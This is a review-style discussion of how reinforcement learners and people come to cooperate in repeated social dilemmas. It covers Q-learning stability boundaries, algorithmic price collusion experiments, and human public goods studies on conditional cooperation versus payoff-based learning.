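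Su and colleagues tested the strategy in games of 20 rounds with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so full cooperation earns 3. In a large population whose members copied successful strategies, it eventually took over, and the average payoff rose from 2.900 to 2.938. In a population of about 50, the average rose from 1.78 to 2.94. Adding a generous form of tit-for-tat instead raised the average only to 2.44.

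The strategy has a weakness that appears in these games only if players make mistakes. According to the preprint's supplementary information, which lists the strategy's reply to every history, it forgives a lone defection only in round 2. If one of two players using it defects by mistake in round 10, they copy each other's last actions and take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would. The strategy's rule for mutual defection does not help because they never defect in the same round. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from the same mistake with only one round of memory.

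The training also makes it hard to attribute the strategy's success to memory. The learner trained against fixed benchmark strategies, and its objectives included doing better than its opponents as well as earning a high payoff. Its reward and co-players, as well as its memory, therefore differed from those of an ordinary Q-learner facing another learner.

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026) placed strategies that remember zero, one or two rounds in the same population. Memory-two strategies made up 61% of the population in the long run, and the overall cooperation rate was about 81%. Cooperation collapsed when players carried out the wrong action more than about 15% of the time. This is better evidence that remembering a second round can be an advantage, but the strategies spread through selection rather than learning. A successful strategy may still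 be hard to learn, especially with a table of 32 entries, many of which a cooperating pair rarely updates.

### Separating information from everything else

Most of these comparisons change both the information in the table and the table's size, and Ku and colleagues' comparison also changes the number of games. In their review, Zheng and colleagues call the choice of state a dilemma because too little information can prevent learners from finding good strategies and too much makes the table unmanageable. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping every table the same size and replacing some real information with decoys.

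With two players, each learner would have a four-row table based on two signals. One signal would be the learner's own last action or a decoy, and the other would be the co-player's last action or a decoy. Each decoy would be the last action of a player in an unrelated pair under the same condition, so it would resemble the real signal but reveal nothing about the game. This gives four conditions with the same table size, payoffs and learning parameters. After training, the experimenter would freeze one player and train a new learner against it to test whether the cooperation could withstand exploitation.

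For groups, each player on the lattice would keep the same twelve neighbours to play with. It would see how many players had cooperated in a set of twelve, made up of m neighbours and 12 − m strangers from distant parts of the lattice. The experimenter would vary m from 0 to 12, once with the player's own action in the state and once without. If cooperation still peaked at three or four real neighbours, too much information would be a likely cause of the decline. If cooperation kept rising with m, the peak that Ku and colleagues found would have to come from the number of games or the size of the table.

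## Does the learned cooperation last?

Two learners can be cooperating when a simulation ends and still be easy to push into defection. Their own random moves may disrupt cooperation, one may defect on purpose, or one may meet a co-player that learns differently from the partner it adapted to. Each threat needs its own test, because a strategy that recovers well from random moves may still be exploitable. Most of the evidence concerns joint-state learners, which record both players' last actions.

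### Cooperation under constant exploration

Many researchers let exploration fade to nothing, after which the players' strategies stop changing. Meylahn and Schäfer keep the learning and exploration rates constant, so their players never settle. At any moment, the highest-valued actions in each player's Q-table make up one of the sixteen memory-one strategies. The players keep moving among the 256 possible pairs of strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure cooperation as the share of time spent in cooperative pairs.

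They prove that players who learn slowly enough keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. This happens because a player's random moves can, by chance, imitate any strategy long enough for the co-player to learn the best reply to it. Neither cooperation nor defection is therefore ever permanent. However, the proof requires a learning rate below 0.0004 at every discount factor in their main simulations, and the players in those simulations used 0.1 or more. They conjecture that the shares of time eventually settle at fixed values, and their simulations support this.

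Meylahn and Schäfer predict which strategies players will use most of the time from how hard each equilibrium is to leave. A player changes strategy when, in some row of its table, the entry for the other action overtakes the entry for its preferred action. This is most likely in the row where the two entries are closest, so Meylahn and Schäfer compare the narrowest gap when both players use win-stay, lose-shift with the narrowest gap when both always defect. They leave out grim trigger because random moves soon turn two grim-trigger players into defectors.

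In the one-parameter game, the gaps are easy to work out if exploration is too rare to matter:

- When both players always defect, cooperating once costs b and changes nothing later, so the gap is b in every row.
- When both play win-stay, lose-shift and made the same move last round, defecting gains b now and loses 1 in the next round. The gap is γ − b.
- When both play win-stay, lose-shift and only one defected last round, defecting avoids a loss of b and restores mutual cooperation one round sooner. The gap is γ + b.

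The narrowest gap under win-stay, lose-shift is γ − b, which is wider than b when γ > 2b. Win-stay, lose-shift is already an equilibrium when γ > b, so players need twice as much patience for cooperation to dominate as they need for it to be possible. With exploration, the general condition is

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε) × [2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]}

and in the one-parameter game it becomes

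γ > 2b / [(1 − ε)(1 − ε − εb)]

At b = 0.2, the threshold for the discount factor is 0.41 with an exploration rate of 0.01 and 0.51 with a rate of 0.1. Once b reaches 0.5, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

### How well the boundary predicts cooperation

Meylahn and Schäfer tested this boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. For each combination, they ran ten simulations of 200 million rounds from different starting tables. They rated the predictions with the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, and weights cooperation and defection equally. A rule that always makes the same prediction scores at most 0.5.

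They report scores of 0.85 to 0.95 overall, but the score depends on what counts as cooperation.

| Criterion for saying that cooperation dominates | Macro F1 score |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy pairs take up more than half of the time spent in the five main pairs | About 0.9 |
| Mutual defection occurs in less than half of rounds | About 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation occurs more than half as often as it would between two win-stay, lose-shift players | 0.7 to 0.9 |
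| Mutual cooperation occurs in at least half of rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |

The boundary therefore marks where mutual defection stops dominating, but it predicts less accurately where mutual cooperation takes over. Exploration accounts for part of the difference. Two players who never abandon win-stay, lose-shift both cooperate in only about 82% of rounds at an exploration rate of 0.1, and in 67% at a rate of 0.2. Near the boundary, there are also many rounds in which only one player cooperates, though each player is exploited about equally often over a whole run.

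The criterion based on strategy pairs is generous, because it counts lose-shift as cooperative although it produces cooperation only every other round.

The range of settings tested is a more serious limit. Meylahn and Schäfer tested learning and exploration rates from 0.1 to 0.2 and discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85. At lower rates, simulations that started from different tables often still differed after 200 million rounds, so they had not yet reached the long-run shares of time. The boundary's score fell to 0.82 when both rates were 0.025. Most of the Q-learning studies described so far use an exploration rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, both outside the tested ranges. For such players, the starting tables may matter more than the long-run shares. A pair that reaches cooperation or defection could stay there for longer than anyone would run the simulation.

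### How random fluctuations help cooperation

If random moves can break up any pair of strategies, they can also free players from defection. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn attribute about half of the final cooperation rate to such fluctuations. To reach that figure, they asked separately when win-stay, lose-shift is stable, how many starting tables lead to it without noise, and what noise adds.

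Their learners differ slightly from Q-learners because they allow for their own future random moves when they estimate the value of the next state. In the one-parameter game, win-stay, lose-shift is stable for these learners when γ > b/(1 − ε)², where ε is the exploration rate. At b = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 without exploration and 0.25 at an exploration rate of 0.1, so exploration has only a modest effect on whether cooperation can be stable.

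Barfuss and Meylahn then removed the noise by updating the tables with exact averages. At most 40–50% of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift from random starting tables. When the players learned from batches of a few thousand rounds, whose averages vary by chance, the share rose above 80% and came close to 100% for many settings.

The course of these simulations suggests why. The share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift kept rising, while the shares playing grim trigger and always defect rose at first and then fell. Noise moved players out of all three equilibria, but apparently less often out of win-stay, lose-shift. Barfuss and Meylahn offered this as a hypothesis, and Meylahn and Schäfer later turned it into a prediction by comparing gaps. Noise helps cooperation only where cooperation is harder to leave than defection. In a game with a large b, the same process should move players towards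 defection.

Learning in batches was also faster. Players reached high cooperation in about 100,000 rounds, compared with about a million when they updated their tables after every round.

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023), an earlier attempt to predict cooperation, covers the low exploration rates that Meylahn and Schäfer left out. (Schaefer and Schäfer are the same economist.) Schaefer simulated joint-state Q-learners with constant learning and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1, running 100 games of a million rounds for each of 150,000 combinations of payoffs and settings.

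Schaefer's predictor, the kinetic log-ratio, comes from evolutionary game theory. It is based on a population in which everyone plays either grim trigger or always defect. If the share of grim trigger players is above a critical level, they earn more than the defectors and their share grows; below that level, it shrinks. The critical level is like the top of a hill, with full cooperation at the bottom of one slope and full defection at the bottom of the other. The predictor compares the heights of the two slopes and adjusts for the discount factor.

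At b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the top of the hill is at a cooperative share of only 2%, so almost any mixed population would move towards cooperation. The kinetic log-ratio is about 8.5. Cooperative strategies begin to appear when this ratio exceeds a cutoff that depends on the learning and exploration rates, and the highest cutoff in the simulations was just under 5. Cooperation should therefore emerge at all the learning and exploration rates Schaefer tried, including the typical exploration rate of 0.01.

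The predictor works well except where grim trigger is barely an equilibrium, but it explains less than Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary. Schaefer chose part of the cutoff to fit the simulations, separately for each learning rate, and did not derive the predictor from how Q-learners update their tables. It is also odd that grim trigger predicts so well, since the cooperative learners mostly cooperated unconditionally, alternated together between cooperation and defection, or played win-stay, lose-shift.

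### A forced price cut

A deliberate deviation is a harder test of cooperation than an exploratory defection, which lasts for one round and is not meant to exploit anyone. Economists have studied deliberate deviations mainly with pricing algorithms. Competing sellers face a social dilemma because each gains by undercutting the others. Economists call cooperation between sellers collusion because it raises the prices buyers pay.

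In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue that Q-learning sellers can learn genuine collusion. Their main evidence is an experiment, published in 2020, in which two sellers chose among 15 prices and each recorded both sellers' last prices. This is the joint state again, with 225 states and 3,375 table entries instead of 4 and 8. The sellers explored less over time, and each of the 1,000 sessions normally ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. On average, the sellers' final profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

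The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The other seller, still following its learned strategy, cut its own price in the next round. Prices then rose gradually and usually returned to their former level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that was forced to cut its price ended up worse off as a result.

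In sessions where both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, when one cut its price, the other responded by charging about 1.54 in the next round, regardless of the size of the cut. The seller who made the cut lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average. The sellers never learned grim trigger. Their limited punishment, followed by a return to cooperation, resembles win-stay, lose-shift, though the return is slower.

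A seller might still profit from a cleverer deviation than a single cut. Calvano's team checked this by calculating each seller's best reply to the other's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were playing a best reply as long as nothing disturbed their usual prices. Across all sessions, sellers earned on average only 0.2% less than they would have with a best reply. After a disturbance, the shortfall was just under 2%.

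### Punishment or incomplete learning

Critics accept that prices stay high but argue that this may be because the sellers have not learned how profitable undercutting is, rather than because undercutting would be punished. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied algorithms that operate batteries and found that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration. If exploration fades too early, an algorithm may keep a low estimate for an action it has hardly tried. Meylahn and Schäfer read this work as a challenge to the idea that the algorithms learn to reward and punish, since the apparent collusion may be an artefact of how learning ended.

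Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that aggressive price wars also followed when they raised a seller's price instead of cutting it. A seller that raises its price has not taken business from its rival, so there is nothing to punish. They also found that some algorithms settled on outcomes worse than competition and punished departures from them. A fall in prices after a cut is therefore weak evidence that the algorithms are trying to deter cuts.

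The price wars may still deter undercutting, even if they also follow price rises. Win-stay, lose-shift players defect after any round in which their moves differed, whichever player caused the difference. A seller with a similar rule would lower its price after a rival's price rise as well as after a cut, and undercutting it would still be unprofitable. Epivent and Lambin accept that this behaviour can occur in equilibrium. The profitability of a deviation is better evidence of deterrence than whether prices fall afterwards, and on that measure the forced price cuts in the 2020 experiment favour Calvano's team.

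*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* shows that algorithms can keep prices high through self-punishment, so checking whether a program responds to its rivals' past prices may miss collusion. The own-action learners in the prisoner's dilemma likewise cooperated stably without recording each other's moves. The paper also tests what happens when one seller's strategy stays fixed and the other seller's algorithm retrains against it. The retrained algorithm learns to exploit a collusive rival through a more complex deviation than a single price cut, so a strategy that withstands a forced cut can still lose to a rival that retrains against it.

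Calvano and colleagues' published reply addresses a different criticism, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who studied asynchronous algorithms, which update only the entry for the price they have just charged. Calvano and colleagues argue that the result depends on whether these algorithms explore at random or mechanically, and that they learn genuinely collusive strategies when they explore at random. This defends random exploration but does not settle whether exploration ends too soon.

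Meylahn and Schäfer designed their study partly to address that objection. Their players never stop exploring, but they still play win-stay, lose-shift much of the time when the discount factor is high enough. So cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not depend on exploration ending. The objection is stronger for pricing games, where a learner has thousands of values to estimate and estimates many of them poorly if it explores only briefly.

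### New partners and unequal settings

All the learners in this section have separate tables, unlike the players in the shared-table proof. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained pairs of Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma, reducing exploration over time, until neither learner had changed its strategy for a billion rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift was common and grim trigger very rare, as in the other studies. But average cooperation did not exceed 60% for any combination of payoffs and discount factor, and there was almost none in several games where grim trigger was an equilibrium. Compared with remembering one round, remembering two lowered cooperation by about 3 percentage points on average, and remembering three lowered it by about 7.

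Even with separate tables, a learner may have adapted to one particular partner. Calvano's team tested this by pairing sellers that had trained with different partners and turning exploration off. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. But the sellers kept updating their tables, and profits nearly returned to their former level in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which algorithms priced competitively instead of colluding when they met opponents from outside their training.

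Having many prices probably makes this problem worse, because sellers from different pairs may have settled on different prices, and each would then treat the other's usual price as a deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two win-stay, lose-shift players would both be cooperating by their third round together at the latest, whatever happened before they met.

A partner with a different discount factor is a greater danger to them. Suppose b = 0.2 and a player that keeps to win-stay, lose-shift meets one that cares only about the current round. The impatient player always defects and earns 1.2 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 0.6, while the win-stay, lose-shift player averages −0.1. The impatient player would earn 1 per round by cooperating, but it gives no weight to later rounds, so the prospect of being punished in them does not deter it from defecting.

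### Choosing the settings strategically

Most simulations give both players the same learning rates, exploration rates and discount factors. But firms choose their own settings, and each would choose the ones that earn it the most. Carissimo and colleagues model this choice as a game between two designers, each of whom controls one Q-learning seller.

In each of 40,000 rounds, the sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 6. The seller with the lower price gets all the customers, and they share the market if their prices are equal. Each designer picks one of ten values for each of the three settings, which gives 1,000 options per designer and a million pairs. Carissimo and colleagues simulated every pair 40 times and gave each designer its seller's average profit over the whole game, including the rounds in which the seller was still learning.

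They found a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. The resulting prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. In every pair of settings that couldn't be changed to help one designer without hurting the other, one seller learned fast, explored often and gave future profits a lot of weight, while the other learned slowly, explored little and gave them little weight, and the second seller earned more.

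Carissimo and colleagues conclude that prices stay high only if the designers coordinate their algorithms' settings, which the paper calls orchestration. If they are right, the cooperation in most simulations arises partly because the researcher gave both players the same convenient settings. It would be unlikely to last between firms that each set up their own algorithm.

The model does not test joint-state learners, though. Each seller's state contains only its rival's last price, and Q-learners with this design failed to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Such a seller cannot learn that its own price affects its rival's next one, so its designer has little reason to make it patient. The near-competitive outcome may come from the choice of state as much as from rivalry between the designers.

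Two other features of the model work against cooperation. Joint-state learners that update after every round can need about a million rounds to reach high cooperation, but these games last 40,000. The designers can choose only constant exploration rates, so the model does not include a firm that trains its algorithm thoroughly and then lets exploration fade.

The equilibrium settings, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22, would be bad for cooperation even with a joint state. Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary, extended beyond the range in which they tested it, implies that learners with these settings would mostly avoid mutual defection only if b were below about 0.06. But designers of joint-state learners might well choose other settings, since patience could be profitable with a joint state.

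### Different algorithms and human opponents

A rival may also use a different kind of algorithm. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov analysed two simple Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma and then simulated more sophisticated algorithms, some of which exploited the seemingly collusive ones. They suggest that better algorithms could in some situations reduce apparent collusion rather than worsen it. This fits the view that some learners cooperate because they have not found a profitable deviation that a stronger rival can find.

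People are even less predictable opponents. In the market experiments in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful algorithms learned a win-stay, lose-shift strategy and punished price deviations. When these algorithms shared a market with people, the results varied greatly because people used many different strategies.

### Joint-state and memoryless learners compared

Under constant exploration, the evidence suggests that cooperation lasts better among joint-state learners than among memoryless ones. Memoryless learners eventually end up in mutual defection, according to Xu and Zhao, but they may take a very long time to get there. Joint-state learners can find win-stay, lose-shift harder to leave than defection. The comparison is indirect, because the two studies used different payoffs, rates and numbers of rounds.

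Joint-state learners also do better against deliberate deviations, because they can respond in the next round. In the 2020 pricing experiment, sellers without memory earned only slightly more than they would have under competition with the same coarse price grid, while sellers that recorded both prices collected most of the available gain. A patient newcomer is also unlikely to exploit a player that keeps to win-stay, lose-shift, since Usui and Ueda's patient Q-learner adopted the same strategy against such a player.

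Neither memoryless learners nor joint-state learners, which observe both players' actions, have a clear advantage with unfamiliar co-players. Coupling between memoryless learners breaks down fairly quickly when one player explores differently, but joint-state sellers also lost most of their gains when they changed partners. Observing both actions also does not protect a learner from an agent that shapes its learning, as M-FOS extorted naive learners that conditioned on both players' last moves.

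Several experiments could make the comparison fairer:

- Run memoryless and joint-state learners with the same payoffs, learning rates, constant exploration rates and number of rounds, and measure the share of time each pair cooperates.
- Pair a joint-state learner with a memoryless one and let both keep learning.
- Give two joint-state learners different learning rates, exploration rates or discount factors in the prisoner's dilemma.
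- Repeat the game between designers with sellers that record both last prices, or let the designers choose what their sellers record.
- Train a shaping agent against a joint-state Q-learner, whose table changes one entry at a time. The naive learners that M-FOS extorted adjusted all their probabilities gradually, so a Q-learner might be easier or harder to lead.

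## Do people learn from others' actions or from their own payoffs?

Researchers often present other-regarding learning as a model of both people and machines. Ku and colleagues call reinforcement learning particularly well suited to modelling human behaviour, partly because neuroscience supports its basic principles. In *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning*, Tamura and Morita (2024) say Q-learning mimics the decisions of people who are less rational than game theory assumes. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues object to self-regarding states because real people observe and respond to their neighbours. If researchers choose other-regarding states for this reason, experiments with people can provide evidence for or against that choice.

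Most of these experiments use the repeated public goods game. People typically contribute about half of their money at first and less as the game goes on. One explanation is that they contribute less when they see others free-ride. The other is that they start out unsure how the game works and learn from their own payoffs that contributing costs them money.

### Evidence that people respond to others' actions

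In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students in Zurich play in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a synergy factor of 0.4. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. They also made an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do. The experimenters then applied one randomly chosen member's table to the other three members' ordinary contributions, so every entry could affect earnings. They ran the game only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

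Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing in any row, and six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less. Only 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average.

Fischbacher and colleagues argue that this pattern would make contributions keep falling in a repeated game. Suppose three members of a group each contribute 90% of the others' average in the previous round, and the fourth never contributes. If the three start at 10 tokens, each sees the others average 6.7 and contributes 6 in the next round. Their contributions then fall to 3.6 and 2.2 in the following two rounds.

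In prisoner's dilemma experiments on networks, how people respond to their neighbours also depends on their own last move. People who cooperated in the last round are more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours did. People who defected respond little to their neighbours, or cooperate slightly less when more neighbours cooperated. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) reviews several experiments with this pattern, which researchers call moody conditional cooperation. A learner could follow such a rule if it recorded both its own last action and the number of cooperating neighbours, as in Li and colleagues' public goods model, but not if it recorded only its neighbours' actions.

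People also copy each other. Zheng and colleagues report that imitation accounted for about 62% of strategy choices in a 2010 experiment by Traulsen and others. Copying can help or harm cooperation, depending on whom people copy. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, groups that paid attention to what was common cooperated considerably more than groups that paid attention to what was successful. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour*, found that copying high earners fitted contributions in an online dilemma better than conformity or copying prestigious players did.

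### Evidence that people learn from their own payoffs

In 2015, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West compared three rules that might explain how people change their contributions, in a study Burton-Chellew describes in *Does behavioral economics show people are altruistic or just confused?* (The Conversation, 2015). Under the first, players keep doing what raised their own earnings and reverse what lowered them. Under the second, they judge success by how much their groupmates earn. Under the third, they cooperate more when their groupmates do.

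The researchers tested these rules in three versions of the game. In one, players put money into a "black box" without knowing that other people were involved. In the standard version, they saw their own earnings and the others' decisions. An enhanced version gave them more information about the others' earnings. The rule based on players' own earnings helped explain their decisions in all three versions. The rule based on groupmates' earnings did not explain decisions in any version, and conditional cooperation was significant only in the standard version. Burton-Chellew suggests that people copy others when they are unsure what to do, and copy less when the costs are clearer.

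Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), tested a more specific prediction. People should learn to free-ride faster when their own contribution has a larger effect on their payoff than other people's contributions do. With a synergy factor of g and n players, they define a player's influence as

influence = (1 − g) / [(1 − g) + g(n − 1)]

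The numerator is the most that players can lose by contributing, as a share of their money. The denominator adds the most they can receive from everyone else. With three players and g = 0.4, influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. It falls to 12% with twelve players and the same g, and to 11% with three players and g = 0.8.

In a black-box experiment with 216 people, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds when players had 43% influence over their own payoffs, but ended at just over 50% when they had 11% or 12%. Data from 237 published public goods games with 17,940 participants showed the same pattern. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round, but they fell faster in games where players had more influence. Influence mattered less when people could see their groupmates' earnings, since they could then learn by comparing themselves with free-riders.

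Concern for others does not easily explain another result. When the synergy factor is above 1, contributing everything is best for both the player and the group, yet people in such games began by contributing only 66% of what they had.

The comparison across published games assumes that the share of conditional cooperators does not depend on group size or on the return from contributing. That assumption may be wrong, because people might tolerate free-riders longer when contributions do more good. Burton-Chellew and West tested several versions of this idea, and all fitted the data less well than influence did. However, they had only average contributions for each game, so they could not follow how individuals responded.

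### Hiding others' contributions or one's own payoff

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, varied only the feedback that participants saw after each round. Their 616 participants in Lausanne played in groups of four for nine rounds, with a synergy factor of 0.4. Everyone read the same instructions and made the same kind of decision.

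| Feedback after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | About 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own payoff | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | About 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their own payoff, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only the others' contributions.

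Players in the payoff-only groups could still work out the others' total contribution from their own payoff. It is therefore more informative to compare people who saw only the others' contributions with people who also saw their own payoff. Showing people their own payoff as well made contributions fall 1.5 points per round faster, although those who understood the game could already calculate it from the contributions and should not have been affected.

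Burton-Chellew and Guérin's data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that seeing others' contributions had a negligible effect. Contributions fell about 0.9 points per round faster in groups that saw them than in groups that saw nothing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 points faster to about 0.5 points slower, so the effect could be zero or more than double the rate of decline.

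Before the main game, each participant also played one round with computers that chose at random. Contributing could not help anyone, but 82% of people contributed, and the average contribution was 41% of their money. In a second such round after the main game, the average was between 27% and 35%, depending on the feedback participants had received. People who had seen their own payoffs reduced their contributions the most.

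Only 25% of participants knew that a player's most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what the others contribute. Most thought it did, which gave them a selfish reason to respond to others. The evidence of confusion therefore counts mainly against fairness as a motive. People who wrongly believe they should match their groupmates still base their actions on those of others, as an other-regarding learner does while pursuing its own payoff.

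### Whether confusion explains human cooperation

Critics have tried to remove the confusion to see whether cooperation disappears. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants which strategies maximise individual and group income. This made no significant difference to their conditional preferences or to their contributions in a repeated game. The result is strong evidence for the critics because the researchers directly manipulated what people knew about the game.

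In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and Wang (2024) required participants to pass a quiz before playing. Participants contributed more with human partners than with computers, and the mix of free-riders and conditional cooperators differed between the two conditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences matter, and suggest that people contribute when playing with computers mainly because of habitual social norms.

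Their quiz may not have removed the confusion. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, note that 74% of participants in the second experiment still gave the wrong answer when asked whether the best contribution depends on what others do. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that the study had no comparison group with a simpler quiz, and that people still cooperated substantially with computers.

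People give more to human partners than to computers, but only the extra amount is evidence of a social motive. The amount they give to computers needs another explanation, such as confusion or habit.

Both accounts also have trouble explaining changes over time. Cooperation often recovers when experimenters unexpectedly restart a game, but people who had simply learned that contributing loses money should not need to learn it again. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes the recovery to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. The downward spiral requires that people's willingness to match others stays the same while their expectations fall. *The stability of conditional cooperation* argues that changing beliefs about others cannot alone explain the decline, and Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite it as evidence that the willingness to match others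 also falls with experience.

### How payoff learning can look like conditional cooperation

Ezaki and colleagues showed that simulated players can appear to respond to their neighbours without observing them. They placed 100 Bush–Mosteller learners on a lattice, each with four neighbours. These learners repeat actions whose payoff exceeds a fixed aspiration level. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each player had access only to its own last action and its average payoff.

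The payoffs produce this pattern. A player who cooperated earns 3 for each cooperating neighbour and 0 for each defecting one, with the total divided by four. A player who defected earns between 1 and 5. The table gives the probability that a player will choose to cooperate next if the aspiration level is 0.5, the sensitivity β is 0.4, and the player was equally likely to cooperate or defect in the last round.

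| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff if it cooperated | Chance of cooperating next | Payoff if it defected | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 55% | 2 | 23% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 3 | 12% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 80% | 4 | 6% |
| 4 | 3 | 88% | 5 | 3% |

After cooperating, the player looks like a conditional cooperator, because its payoff is more satisfying when more of its neighbours cooperate. After defecting, any payoff satisfies it, and a higher payoff makes it more likely to defect again.

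The second effect is weaker in the simulations, probably because players who defect are often already unlikely to choose cooperation, so that chance can't fall much further. The simulated players also do the opposite of what they chose 20% of the time. If a defector's chance of choosing cooperation was already 10%, its actual chance of cooperating next ranges only from about 25% with no cooperating neighbours to 20% with four. An experimenter would see the moody pattern, in which cooperators respond to their neighbours and defectors hardly do.

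The pattern was strongest when the aspiration level was between S and P, so that players were disappointed only when exploited. Such a learner resembles a noisy version of grim trigger. With an aspiration between P and R, as in win-stay, lose-shift, the pattern disappeared and players, unlike people, cooperated more after defecting than after cooperating. An earlier model by Cimini and Sánchez produced moody behaviour with win-stay, lose-shift, but its players tracked their neighbours and learned how strongly to respond to them.

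Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, fitted four models to 4,000 human decisions. In two of the models, cooperation depended on what the other players had done, and in one of these it also depended on the player's own last move. The other two were reinforcement models that used only the player's own actions and payoffs. People played 20 rounds each of a four-person prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, with either the same partners throughout or new ones each round.

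The reinforcement models fitted the prisoner's dilemma data best, whether partners were fixed or changing. They also fitted the public goods data best when partners changed, but the moody model fitted best when partners were fixed. Of the four models, simple conditional cooperation fitted worst in every case. The differences were mostly small, and Horita and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning describes people about as well as the moody model does.

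This does not confirm the mechanism in the earlier simulations. The fitted aspiration level was below the lowest possible payoff, so players would have been satisfied even when exploited, whereas the simulated players mostly lost the moody pattern at such low aspirations. The human pattern also differed because, with fixed partners, people who had defected cooperated more when others had cooperated, although a high payoff from defecting should have encouraged them to defect again. This may be because everyone in a group that has cooperated for several rounds is more inclined to cooperate.

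The participants also saw everyone's decisions and payoffs, so a model that ignores others' actions could fit their behavior well even if they had learned from those actions.

### How to tell payoff learning from conditioning

An experiment can separate the two explanations by making payoffs and others' actions vary independently. One way is to add a random bonus or loss to each person's payoff while showing them everyone's contributions. Only payoff learners would respond to the random changes. Another way is to show people the choices of a second group that cannot affect their payoffs. Payoff learners would ignore these choices, while people who follow what others do might copy them.

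Even in ordinary games, researchers can test payoff learning against conditional cooperation by looking at people who have just defected. If their neighbours cooperated, payoff learning predicts more defection because defecting paid well, while conditional cooperation predicts less. Shared history can confound this test unless the experimenter randomly assigns new partners each round. In Horita and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the response to others' cooperation disappeared when partners changed. This suggests that the response came from reciprocity or shared history, since payoff learning would continue with new partners.

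People cannot learn during a one-shot game. The Zurich students had no payoffs to learn from when they filled in their tables, yet half of them chose to give more when others gave more. Payoff-based learning may explain how contributions change, but explaining why people began with conditional plans also requires prior experience, mistaken beliefs or social preferences.

Recent experiments have not settled whether people learn from others' actions or from their own payoffs. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation*, a 2025 field experiment in Namibia, varied whether people knew who their groupmates were. Contributions remained confidential and the game had only one round, so the experiment could not test what people learn from others' actions. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes repeated public goods games with a method that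 infers what players want from how they play.

### Comparing people with artificial learners

A model that fails to describe people in experiments may still describe machines correctly. People usually play for 10 to 25 rounds, whereas the Q-learners in Ku and colleagues' simulations played for two million. People also arrive with habits and beliefs about cooperation, while most Q-learners start with random Q-tables. The decline in human contributions over nine rounds is therefore weak evidence of where a Q-learner would end up.

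Similar behaviour is also weak evidence that people and machines learn in the same way. Ku and colleagues note that their learners prefer cooperation more strongly when more of their neighbours cooperate, as conditional cooperators do. But the Bush–Mosteller simulations produced the same pattern in players that saw none of their neighbours' actions. A better test of Ku and colleagues' model would be whether people also cooperate most when they have three or four neighbours.

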